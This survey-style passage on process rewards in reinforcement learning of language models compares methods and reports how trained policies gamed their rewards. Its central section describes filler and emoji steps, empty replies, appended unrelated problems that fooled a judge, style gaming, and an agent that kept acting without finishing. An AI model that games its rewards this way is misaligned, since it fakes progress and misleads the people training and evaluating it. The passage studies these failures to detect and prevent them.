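| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

The gains over the middle column, which is the fairer baseline, are a modest 1.0 to 1.5 points, but the PRM added only about 10% to the time per step. By contrast, a method that mixed a PRM's average step score into a single reward for the whole solution did worse than GRPO on all three models. Locating an error seems more useful than averaging step scores.

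Prefix rewards from 0.3 to 0.7 worked about equally well, but a reward of 0.9 reduced the 4-billion-parameter base model's accuracy to 33.0%, below GRPO. Giving credit for the whole prefix encouraged the policy to split its work into many tiny steps, so the final version gives no credit for the last part of the prefix.

Liu and colleagues also analyze a theoretical problem with H steps, two options at each step, and only one correct sequence of choices. Learning from outcomes takes on the order of 2^H/H attempts, while learning from correct prefixes takes on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, these expressions are about 52,000 and 20. The proof assumes a perfect error detector and a single correct path, so it shows why partial credit can help on hard problems but not by how much.

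The experiment on restarting from good prefixes is less convincing than it looks. For eight of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed in all 32 full attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a good prefix. However, it had 32 continuations for each prefix and up to 32 prefixes per problem, or as many as 1,024 continuations, so some of those successes probably came from the extra tries.

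### Using the policy's own confidence

*GRPO-VPS* needs neither a judge nor a PRM. It divides a solution into segments, appends the known correct answer at the end of each one, and measures how probable the policy finds that answer given the reasoning so far. A segment's score is the change in this probability. Each segment's advantage is then

A_{i,k} = r_i − mean(r) + 1.2 × (C_k − C_{k−1})

where r_i is the outcome reward and C_k is the probability of the correct answer after segment k. Suppose three of eight solutions are right, so each wrong one starts at −0.375. If a segment of a wrong solution raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its advantage is −0.375 + 0.48 = +0.105. The policy then learns to repeat that segment even though the solution failed.

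Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Responses also became 11–14% shorter. However, the confidence signal could not replace the outcome reward. In an ablation, accuracy was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the outcome reward alone and 50.1% with the confidence signal alone.

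The paper also compares the confidence changes with human step labels from PRM800K. Excluding neutral steps, the F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, but F1 depends heavily on the proportion of steps that are correct. If 60% were correct and F1 measured how well the method identifies them, labeling every step correct would also give 0.75.

The more basic limitation is that confidence in the right answer doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. As with *Math-Shepherd*'s automatic step labels, an unjustified step gets credit if it makes the right answer more likely. A "miracle step" that recalls a memorized answer could get a lot of credit. This is the main reason to use a judge.

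Xie and colleagues reimplemented the method, and SRaR beat it by 10.9 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. But outcome-only DAPO also beat the reimplementation by 5.6 points, so the comparison isn't good evidence that rubrics alone account for SRaR's lead.

The three methods provide a signal in different situations:

| | SRaR | VPPO | *GRPO-VPS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step in a right solution | Can reduce its advantage | No effect | Reduces its advantage if the answer becomes less probable |
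| Correct step in a wrong solution | Can raise its advantage | Raises its advantage if it comes before the first error | Raises its advantage if the answer becomes more probable |
| Group with only right answers | Signal if rubric scores differ | No signal | Signal |
| Group with only wrong answers | Signal if rubric scores differ | Signal if there is a good prefix | Signal |

If most of a run's uniform groups contain only wrong answers, VPPO is a sensible first choice because it requires the least from the scorer. If the main problem is right answers reached through unsound reasoning, only a judge that reads the steps addresses it directly.

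### Where to divide a solution

Step scores also depend on where one step ends and the next begins. SRaR and VPPO mark steps with headings that the policy writes. These are easy to detect, but the steps may not correspond to single operations. SRaR's solutions averaged only 1.6 to 3.6 steps on the benchmarks, so a single score can cover a long stretch of reasoning with several different operations.

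*GRPO-VPS* instead splits each response near points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, because the solution could often take a different direction there. It selects roughly the 5% most uncertain tokens and starts a new segment after about every four of them. This works without headings and led to higher accuracy than dividing each response into six equal parts.

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores to set the boundaries. Its method, PASS, groups stretches of text with similar scores into chunks and gives every token in a chunk the same credit. This addresses cases where the scored units are smaller or larger than the decisions that matter. But the boundaries then depend on the scorer, so if a judge misses an error, PASS could group that error with the sound reasoning around it.

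PASS also normalizes process, outcome and format rewards separately. *DeepSeekMath* sums step scores, which favours longer solutions when the scores are positive and stopping early when they are negative. PASS divides by length to remove both incentives.

Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements over GRPO in mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts. Their signals came from a learned PRM and a comparison with a teacher model, not from a judge with a rubric. But PASS accepts any numerical step score, so it could be combined with SRaR's judge. The length correction would be useful in any method that adds up scores over later steps.

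## How models exploit process rewards, and how to detect and prevent it

A policy can often raise its process reward without reasoning any better. It can exploit the scorer's mistakes or the formula that combines step scores into one reward. The second exploit works even with an accurate scorer, because a step can be true and still contribute nothing to the solution.

### Sum, average and minimum

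Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the third step contains a mistake. Correcting the mistake would raise the reward, but the policy may not know how. It could more easily add five filler steps, such as restatements of the problem, or write one harmless sentence and stop. If each filler step and the harmless sentence score 0.9, the rewards are:

| Rule | Original solution | With five filler steps | One harmless sentence |
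|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Adding filler steps raises the reward a lot when step scores are summed, slightly when they are averaged, and not at all when the reward is the lowest step score. But under both the average and the minimum, a single empty sentence scores higher than a serious attempt with one mistake. None of these rules is safe unless another part of the reward requires an answer.

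In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with Proximal Policy Optimization, using a reward for right answers plus the sum of the PRM's step scores. The policy learned to write long series of tiny steps such as "Solve.", and eventually steps that contained a single word or an emoji. One of these solutions received a total reward of 146, while a right answer was worth 5. Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on the answer reward alone. With the PRM scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data.

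Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold are penalized and the rest earn nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, the four steps in the example earn 0, 0, −0.8 and 0, and filler steps add no reward. The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It counts the last step's score as zero and gives that step no process reward, so the steps in the example earn 0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Because the differences cancel, the process rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow.

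With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%. The ablation is good evidence that bounding the total prevents this collapse, but a lead of 0.9 points over the answer reward doesn't show that the policy learned much from the PRM. Normalizing the scores as in *DeepSeekMath* only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Penalizing each step or dividing by length did not reliably help either. In tests on artificial solutions, both could still give a repetitive solution a higher total than the correct one it came from.

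### Training on the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum. They point out that people who use PRMs to rank solutions often compare the lowest step scores, so training on a sum optimizes something different from what made PRMs successful. Their method, PURE, gives step t of an n-step solution the return

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

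where r_t is the score of step t and w is the worst step. The return is the total reward from a step onward, before subtracting a baseline. In the example, the four returns are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

To implement this without changing the rest of the training code, PURE reweights the scores:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

A small temperature T puts almost all the weight on the worst step. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the reweighted scores in the example add up to 0.101, and adding five filler steps raises the total only to 0.102. At T = 1, the same five steps would raise the total from 0.56 to 0.73, so the model would again have an incentive to pad.

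In their ablation, T = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, compared with 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. However, the ablation supposedly included answer rewards, and its scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those in the main results for a run without them, so one of the two tables may be mislabelled.

The comparison with summation is much clearer. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with summed PRM scores, once alone and once with answer rewards, and both runs collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Runs that used the minimum instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as training on answers alone in about 30% of the steps.

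The next table gives average accuracy at the best checkpoint. In the combined runs, only about 800 of the 8,000 problems had an answer reward:

| Model | Answer reward on all problems | Minimum PRM score | Minimum PRM score and some answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward's five-point lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a test of 40 competition problems, where the score was 82.5% compared with 60.0%. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points. On the other two models, the lead stays above three points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the headline result suggests.

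### Three ways to exploit the scores

PURE's PRM was one of the best open models at finding first errors on ProcessBench, with an F1 score of 57.5. The policies still exploited it in three ways.

The first was planning without solving. The PRM gave high scores to opening steps that described an approach and low scores to calculations with mistakes. Summing the scores therefore made the policy plan more and calculate less. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps listing identities to apply and never calculated anything. Taking the minimum instead removes this incentive because extra planning steps don't raise the lowest score.

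The second exploit was putting the whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average score per step from each step of a solution. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1, so the policy learned to omit the blank lines that separated its steps. A baseline for each token, normalized by the maximum response length, removed the bias. SRaR without its normalization also collapsed to a single step, for a similar reason.

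In the third exploit, the model wrote almost nothing, and its responses became "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or empty text. With the PRM as the only reward, this began around training step 270, when the PRM reward rose and accuracy fell. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable when a PRM of this kind is the only reward. In their comparison, adding answer rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

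Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues found the same failure with a different PRM (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, using the lowest step score from a Qwen PRM as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward was a perfect 1.0 and accuracy was zero, because the policy always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. The problems were far too hard for this model, so there was little good reasoning to reinforce, which may explain why it failed sooner than PURE.

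The same PRM had passed a more direct test, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Their best sequence raised a smaller PRM's score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the sequences they tried only lowered the Qwen PRM's score. An attack like this can't replace a pilot run, because it keeps the flawed solution in place, while a policy in training could leave the solution out.

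### The collapse at step 365

An answer reward doesn't prevent every collapse. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward but doubled the process part. Accuracy and reward fell sharply at step 365.

Wrong responses had already become longer and more repetitive than right ones, apparently without harm. At step 361, for the first time, some right responses were highly repetitive or long enough to reach the length limit, and the answer checker still gave them full credit. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these responses caused the collapse by teaching the policy to repeat itself. The collapse took only about five updates, one per training step.

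They tried to fix this by giving highly repetitive responses a reward of 0 even when the answer was right. This barely helped, because the filter only detected repeated strings and the policy began to repeat the same idea in different words. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the filter never removed all the suspect responses. The repetitive right answers could also have been a symptom of a policy that was already failing.

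It is also unclear what role the doubled weight played, because Cheng and colleagues analyse this run on its own. Lowering the process weight, or reducing it over time as some teams do, is a reasonable precaution, but this run doesn't test it.

Plotting repetition and truncation separately for right and wrong answers helps with monitoring. A combined curve would have been rising long before step 361, so the change in the right answers would have been easy to miss. Someone checking the charts every hour is likely to be too slow, so the training program should stop the run automatically.

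### What the minimum costs

Using the minimum step score as the reward makes it very sensitive to a single scoring mistake. Suppose a solution has twenty sound steps, and the scorer gives nineteen of them 0.9 but mistakenly gives one 0.1. The average falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, but the minimum falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the scorer makes this mistake on 3% of sound steps, independently, it will give a low reward to 46% of sound twenty-step solutions but only 14% of sound five-step ones. The minimum therefore creates an incentive to write fewer steps, even though it removes the incentive to add filler.

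PURE also gives little guidance on steps other than the worst one. If two steps score 0.1 and 0.2, correcting the 0.2 step changes nothing until the policy has corrected the 0.1 step. Sound steps before the worst one get the same low return as the worst step, so PURE still penalizes good work in failed solutions.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids combining step scores by looking only for the first mistake, as VPPO does. A teacher model solves the problem and, if its answer is right, checks each wrong rollout against its own solution. Tokens from the mistake onward keep the usual negative advantage, while earlier tokens start at zero. The algorithm then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group.

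In the earlier group of three right and five wrong answers, the usual advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. If all the solutions are equally long and each wrong one makes its first mistake halfway through, the average is +0.24. Subtracting that average gives the right solutions +1.05, the correct halves of the wrong solutions −0.24, and the remaining halves −1.02. The policy is penalized less for correct work in a wrong solution, but it gains nothing by writing more of it before a mistake.

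Han and colleagues describe this design as naturally resistant to reward hacking. Yet their formula allows positive credit for the sound part of a failed solution, and they set that credit to zero to stop the policy from exploiting length. They also treat any response that exceeds the length limit as wrong from the first token. These precautions seem wise, since a policy can easily write a long, valid introduction to a failed solution.

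The teacher doesn't have to locate the mistake perfectly. In a test on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, three teachers given a correct reference solution rejected no right solutions but accepted seven to nine of the wrong ones. On average, they placed the first mistake one to four sentences away from where human annotators did. Cliff still improved on GRPO by about 7% across twelve combinations of models and tasks.

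### Exploiting a judge that explains its verdicts

A judge that reads the whole solution and explains its verdict on each step should notice an empty response more easily than a PRM that reads step by step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained such a judge and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy without known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model produced the step labels for training the judge by checking each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step.

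When the reward was only the judge's final verdict on the solution, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. This suggests that a model-based process reward can work without an answer check. But the judge had learned from a much larger model, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. The result also depended on strict format rules, and several variants of the reward failed.

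**Appended solutions.** Without the format rules, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve. In one response, it wrongly answered 2.5 to a question about a woman's walk, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and the judge gave it full marks. Tan and colleagues' rubric-only policy learned the same exploit.

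Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving zero reward unless the response had exactly one answer section, one boxed answer and no text after it. Without these rules, a run with a judge that gives only an overall verdict also collapsed, around step 400, although its reward rose more slowly.

**Step inflation.** Another variant mixed the verdict with the average step score:

r = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

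The policy solved one problem correctly in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. In the longer solution, it split simple conversions between number bases into several sentences. Training with this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared.

GRPO's normalization can turn a small reward for adding steps into a large advantage. If the judge marks one step wrong in each solution, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only 0.011. But if 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group have 19 steps, one has 39, and all receive the same verdict, the longest solution gets an advantage of +3.87.

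Solutions also grew longer under Selective Advantage, a variant that keeps positive advantages only for steps marked correct and negative ones only for steps marked wrong. The judge missed more mistakes as solutions became longer. Under this rule, a failed solution with no step marked wrong gets no penalty, so the model can avoid the penalty by making a solution too long to check.

**Reduction to one step.** A third variant, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work, divides each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, then normalizes the results across all steps in the group. Suppose a group contains two sound solutions, one with four steps and one with a single step. The four steps score 0.25 each and the single step scores 1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalized scores are −0.5 and +2. The algorithm then credits each step with the sum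 of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so the first step of the four-step solution gets −2 and the one-step solution gets +2. The policy learned to put everything into one step.

The runs that showed unbounded growth under Selective Advantage and reduction to one step had no step penalties. Rahman and colleagues name these penalties as the remedy but don't define them, so other teams can't copy them directly. Selective Advantage later gave the best average on three benchmarks, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. That lead equals about three AIME problems, a small gain given that the reward is easier to exploit.

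### Separating style from substance

A process reward can also rise because the policy has learned a style that the scorer rates highly. Tiwari and colleagues tested for this in a second run, using the last step score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

They then had a language model reword the policy's responses to held-out problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so 43% of the gain depended on style. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning.

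A team can easily repeat this test with a judge by rewording a sample of recent high-scoring solutions, checking that the mathematics is unchanged, and scoring them again. Some drop is normal, so the team should also reword solutions from before training as a baseline. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average.

### From the logs to a remedy

The table lists common warning signs, each with a likely cause and the first thing to try. The causes can overlap, so it is worth reading a few dozen recent responses before changing the reward.

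| What the logs show | Likely cause | First remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | The policy exploits the scorer's errors | Add answer rewards, or give process credit only to right answers | Comparison runs by Cheng and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues |
| Length and step count rise, but accuracy doesn't | Summed or averaged scores reward filler | Use the minimum, or Clip with Delta | Ablations by Cheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues |
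| Step count falls to one while the response stays long | The baseline or normalization favours fewer steps | Remove the dependence on step count | Cheng and colleagues report that a token-level baseline worked |
| Responses become very short and lack a final answer | The scorer rewards the absence of mistakes | Add answer rewards and give zero to responses without an answer | A comparison run supports answer rewards; the zero rule is common practice |
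| Responses contain several answers or continue after the first | The judge grades an added problem | Allow one answer and no text after it | Runs with and without the rule by Rahman and colleagues |
| Right answers become repetitive or reach the length limit | The answer checker ignores the repetition | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and reduce the process weight | Common practice; a filter for repeated strings failed |

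Several other remedies have less support and should be treated only as common practice. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that gives full marks for the exact answer regardless of the process score, and subtracts 0.3 if the policy repeats itself without reaching that answer. The penalty keeps repetitive failures from earning much partial credit, but it would not have applied to the repetitive correct answers in PURE's collapse.

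Another option is to tell the judge which exploit to look for. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques began repeating the same one, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. The researchers prompted the judge to check first for repeated arguments. A language model may detect reworded repetition that a string filter misses, although the policy could learn to evade this check too.

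Rewards for length need similar care. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, the policy filled its responses with line breaks or repeated text to earn a length reward. Some runs collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The researchers responded by giving half the reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only at a greater length. When a process reward is meant to improve reasoning, it is simpler to leave out the length reward.

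## Process rewards in long tasks with tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a search engine, and the tool's output is added to its context for the next turn. Every tool call ends a turn, so the steps have natural boundaries and don't have to be inferred from headings or uncertain tokens.

Successful outcomes are rarer in long tasks. If a task takes ten decisions and the policy gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it succeeds in 60% of attempts. With 60 decisions it succeeds in 4.6%, and 69% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success at all. A process reward could supply the signal missing from these groups, but an agent can also keep collecting it for work that looks useful without ever finishing the task.

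### Scoring searches against general principles

A search query has no reference answer, so its correctness is hard to judge. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, therefore scored each turn against a few general principles. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main principles are that the model should extract the right information, write a suitable query, and decide correctly whether to search. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned for this, picks the principles that apply to a turn, writes a short analysis, and gives a score such as 4 out of 6.

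One question was whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. The policy searched for the word "query", got a page about Quaker spiritual exercises, and still gave the right answer. The judge scored the turn 1 out of 6. It caught the useless search but accepted the policy's claim that King Diamond, who is Danish, was born in Germany.

If p_t is the score for turn t as a fraction of the maximum, and o is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, their method, ReNorm, gives the turn the reward

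r_t = p_t + o − 1

The reward for the final answer is o. A turn scored 4/6 earns +0.67 if the final answer is right and −0.33 if it is wrong. A turn scored 1/6 earns +0.17 or −0.83. The 1 in the formula comes from assuming that p_t and o each average about one half.

Suppose one attempt makes two decent searches, each scored 4/6, and gives a wrong answer. Another makes one poor search, scored 1/6, and gives a right one. The table shows the total reward under each rule, and the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model on three sets of general questions:

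| Rule | Wrong answer, two decent searches | Right answer, one poor search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (a method called Search-R1) | 0 | 1 | 42.9% |
| Raw score added at each turn | 1.33 | 1.17 | 38.4% |
| Sum of the scores added to the outcome | 1.33 | 1.17 | 44.6% |
| Sum rescaled to between 0 and 1, then added | 0.67 | 1.17 | 43.6% |
| ReNorm | −0.67 | 1.17 | 49.1% |

(The rescaled totals assume that the scores are divided by the number of turns.)

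Under two of the rules, the failed attempt receives a higher reward than the successful one. That can't fully explain the results, because rescaling ranks the attempts correctly but did no better than the plain sum. The low figure for raw scores also comes almost entirely from one test, PopQA, where accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 38.2% for outcome-only training. The methods performed about the same on the other two tests, which is odd given how similar the questions are across the tests.

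The size of ReNorm's lead also depends on which methods and tests are compared. ZeroSearch, another outcome-only method, averaged 47.1% on the same three tests. Over all seven tests in the study, ReNorm averaged 37.5% with the small model, compared with 32.7% for the best outcome-only method, and 40.0% with the larger model, compared with 38.1%.

### How much of ReNorm's gain comes from the judge

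Xu, Li and colleagues tested their judge on a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of good and bad steps. It scored 61.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. That is weak by the standards of earlier sections, so it is surprising that training on its scores helped at all.

Part of the gain may come from ReNorm repeating the outcome at every turn. A right answer raises each turn's reward by a full point, as much as the judge's entire range. A control that gives every turn the same judge score would show how much of the gain comes from this repetition alone. The judge does seem to matter, since accuracy fell to 35.5% without the principles.

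A judge must also format its scores reliably. Two general models that the researchers tried as judges, one with 235 billion parameters, returned a valid score only about 70–90% of the time. Repeated failures can keep rewards low and eventually make training collapse, so anyone using a judge should log the share of its outputs that the training program can read.

Training with ReNorm can reinforce failed attempts, although Xu, Li and colleagues say that it gives them no positive credit. Failed attempts get no positive reward, but the team trains with Proximal Policy Optimization, which calculates an advantage by subtracting a value model's prediction from the reward still to come. If the value model predicts −0.8 and a failed attempt earns −0.33, the advantage is +0.47, so training reinforces the attempt.

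Like other summed step scores, ReNorm's rewards favour padding when the answer is right and giving up early when it is wrong. A limit of two or three turns per question left few steps to add or skip, but an agent with 60 turns could add or skip many.

The evidence that ReNorm stabilizes training is suggestive. Training reward rose steadily under ReNorm on one dataset with the 3-billion-parameter model, while the outcome-only run and runs with other scorers collapsed before step 300 or fluctuated severely. Process and outcome rewards rose together under ReNorm, which is a better sign than a rising process reward alone. But these are training curves, and the test results come from each run's best checkpoint, so neither would show a later decline in held-out accuracy.

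### An agent that kept working and didn't finish

Video editing takes many more turns. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, built 797 tasks from 49 films and their trailers, with 716 for training and 81, from separate films, for validation. In each task, the agent chooses clips for part of a trailer, puts clips in order, trims them, or finishes the sound and transitions (Fine Cut). After outcome-only training, Fine Cut tasks took more than 60 turns on average, while the others took 30 to 40.

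The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn three times, and the average was the process reward. Each turn then received the advantage

A_{i,t} = A_out,i + λ × A_proc,i,t

where A_proc,i,t compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts. This is essentially the SRaR calculation with an adjustable weight, λ. In one run λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. In another it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there.

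With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward declined after update 30. These are the scores of the final checkpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Choosing clips | Ordering | Trimming | Fine Cut | Overall | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.3% |
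| Fixed process weight | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 6.2% |

The policy trained with the fixed weight made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training. It kept inspecting footage and gathering evidence until it ran out of budget. Its score for choosing clips was about the same as the score for selecting every candidate (0.48).

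PAPO also normalizes the two rewards separately, so separate normalization alone doesn't prevent this failure. This setup lacked PAPO's other protection, because unfinished attempts could still earn process credit.

Comparing rollouts by turn number may have made things worse. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight rollouts inspect more footage and score 0.8, while the eighth submits its finished edit and scores 0.6. The submission gets a process advantage of −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. If four of the eight rollouts eventually succeed, including this one, and the rest get zero, its outcome advantage is only +0.94. Training would then discourage submitting a successful edit. Zhao and colleagues don't report how their judge scored submissions, but a team could easily check its own judge's scores in its logs.

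### Reducing the process weight

Reducing the weight to zero undid most of the damage and kept some of the benefit. The policy still viewed more footage than after outcome-only training (130 frames per attempt, up from 84) and wrote longer reasoning, but it usually finished. It scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 for outcome-only training and 0.334 for the fixed weight.

Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut, where the score rose by 45%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attempts at Fine Cut mix good and bad turns more than attempts at the other tasks, so a single outcome score is less informative about any one turn. The process judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns positive and 36% negative on Fine Cut, compared with 43–55% positive and 9–12% negative on the other tasks. Their explanation is a plausible reason to use process rewards on tasks with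 such mixed attempts, but four kinds of task are too few to establish a pattern.

The same result could also arise because the outcome and process judges give high scores to the same features of an edit. Fine Cut is the only task whose outcome score comes entirely from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the process judge is a different Gemini model. A program scores the choosing and ordering tasks, where the schedule changed the scores by −0.02 and +0.05, respectively. A check by human editors would help to show whether the edits improved.

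The timing of the reduction is also specific to this run, because the researchers chose it after seeing when the fixed weight began to fail. A team with a different task would need its own pilot run, or a rule that lowers the weight once the share of unfinished attempts starts to rise. And 50 updates are too few to show whether the benefit of early process rewards lasts.

A denser signal alone is not enough to improve performance. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model to match, at every token, a teacher model that could see extra information. The overall score was 0.277 when the teacher saw reference answers, slightly below the untrained model's score, and 0.044 when it saw suggestions for each turn.

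### Checking the work with programs

A program can check some parts of an agent's work without a judge. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents separate checkers for four kinds of task. For questions that require several searches, the checker tests whether cited text appears in the source. For code, it reruns the tests the agent ran. For mathematics, it checks numerical equalities, and for images, it repeats the crops the agent made. The method weights the scores within one attempt so that they add up to at most 1.

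The total reward from turn t onward is

R_t = w × o + (1 − w) × (p_t + p_{t+1} + … + p_T)

where T is the last turn. The algorithm then normalizes R_t over the rollouts for the same problem that reached turn t. The two rewards are thus combined before normalization, the reverse of PAPO's order. For the first 50 of 500 updates, w is 1 and only the outcome counts. After that, the program draws a new w at random between 0 and 1 for each group.

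On HotpotQA, a test of questions that need evidence from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model gave these results:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.8% |
| Process only, from known evidence | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language-model judge | 58.3% |
| Outcome and the checker | 60.2% |
| Outcome and known evidence | 61.4% |

The process-only result shows that good intermediate work achieves little without a reward for the answer. Accuracy barely changed even though the process reward used the dataset's own annotations of the relevant evidence, which made the scorer about as good as it could be.

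The checker beat outcome-only training by 2.5 points on 7,405 questions, more than sampling error in the test would explain. The hyperparameters list only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The gain was about the same with Proximal Policy Optimization. Averaged over five benchmarks, the checkers improved the 4-billion-parameter model from 45.0% to 48.0% and a 9-billion-parameter model from 51.4% to 53.7%. The language-model judge did slightly better than the checker on mathematics problems with images, where the checker could repeat a crop but couldn't check whether the policy had interpreted the picture correctly.

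### Why combining the rewards first might work here

As in the comparison of PAPO with multiplication, the order matters only in mixed groups, where the reward that varies more can outweigh the other. The random weight changes which reward varies more. For example, if two of four attempts are right and two are wrong, one attempt in each pair might score 0.9 on process and the other 0.3. At w = 0.9, the right answers earn 0.99 and 0.93 and the wrong ones 0.09 and 0.03, so correctness accounts for most of the difference. At w = 0.1, the right answers earn 0.91 and 0.37 and the wrong ones 0.81 and 0.27, so the process score matters more, and a well-supported wrong answer earns more than a poorly supported right one. Training includes both kinds of group, so neither reward is always outweighed.

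The limit on the process total also provides some protection, because without it a long failed attempt could receive more reward than a short successful one. With the limit, a right answer receives at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, averaged over all values of w. The updates don't average out exactly this way, because normalization rescales each group.

The checkers are also harder to exploit than a judge, which may be why the process reward could stay on until the end. The schedule is nearly the opposite of the one for video editing, where process rewards were used first and then removed. Starting with only the outcome reward at least lets the policy practice finishing tasks before intermediate work is rewarded. The attempts were also short, capped at three to five turns in the listed settings, so the policy had little room to delay its answer. Xu, Pei and colleagues acknowledge this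 limitation, although their title includes the term "long-horizon".

Any of these features could explain why the method worked. The experiments didn't include a comparison with separate normalization, or runs without the random weight or the outcome-only start, so the results don't justify abandoning PAPO's order when the scorer is a fallible judge.

### How much data a learned scorer needs

A team can also train a PRM on the agent's own attempts. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces AgentPRM, which does this without a rubric. It estimates an action's value as the average return of all rollouts that took the same action in the same situation. These labels resemble *Math-Shepherd*'s soft estimates, but they come from whole rollouts that happen to pass through the same point.

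Choudhury tested it on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model started with a success rate of 64.9%. Each round consisted of training a new PRM on the latest policy's rollouts, then training the policy against that PRM. After three rounds, the success rate was 88.1%.

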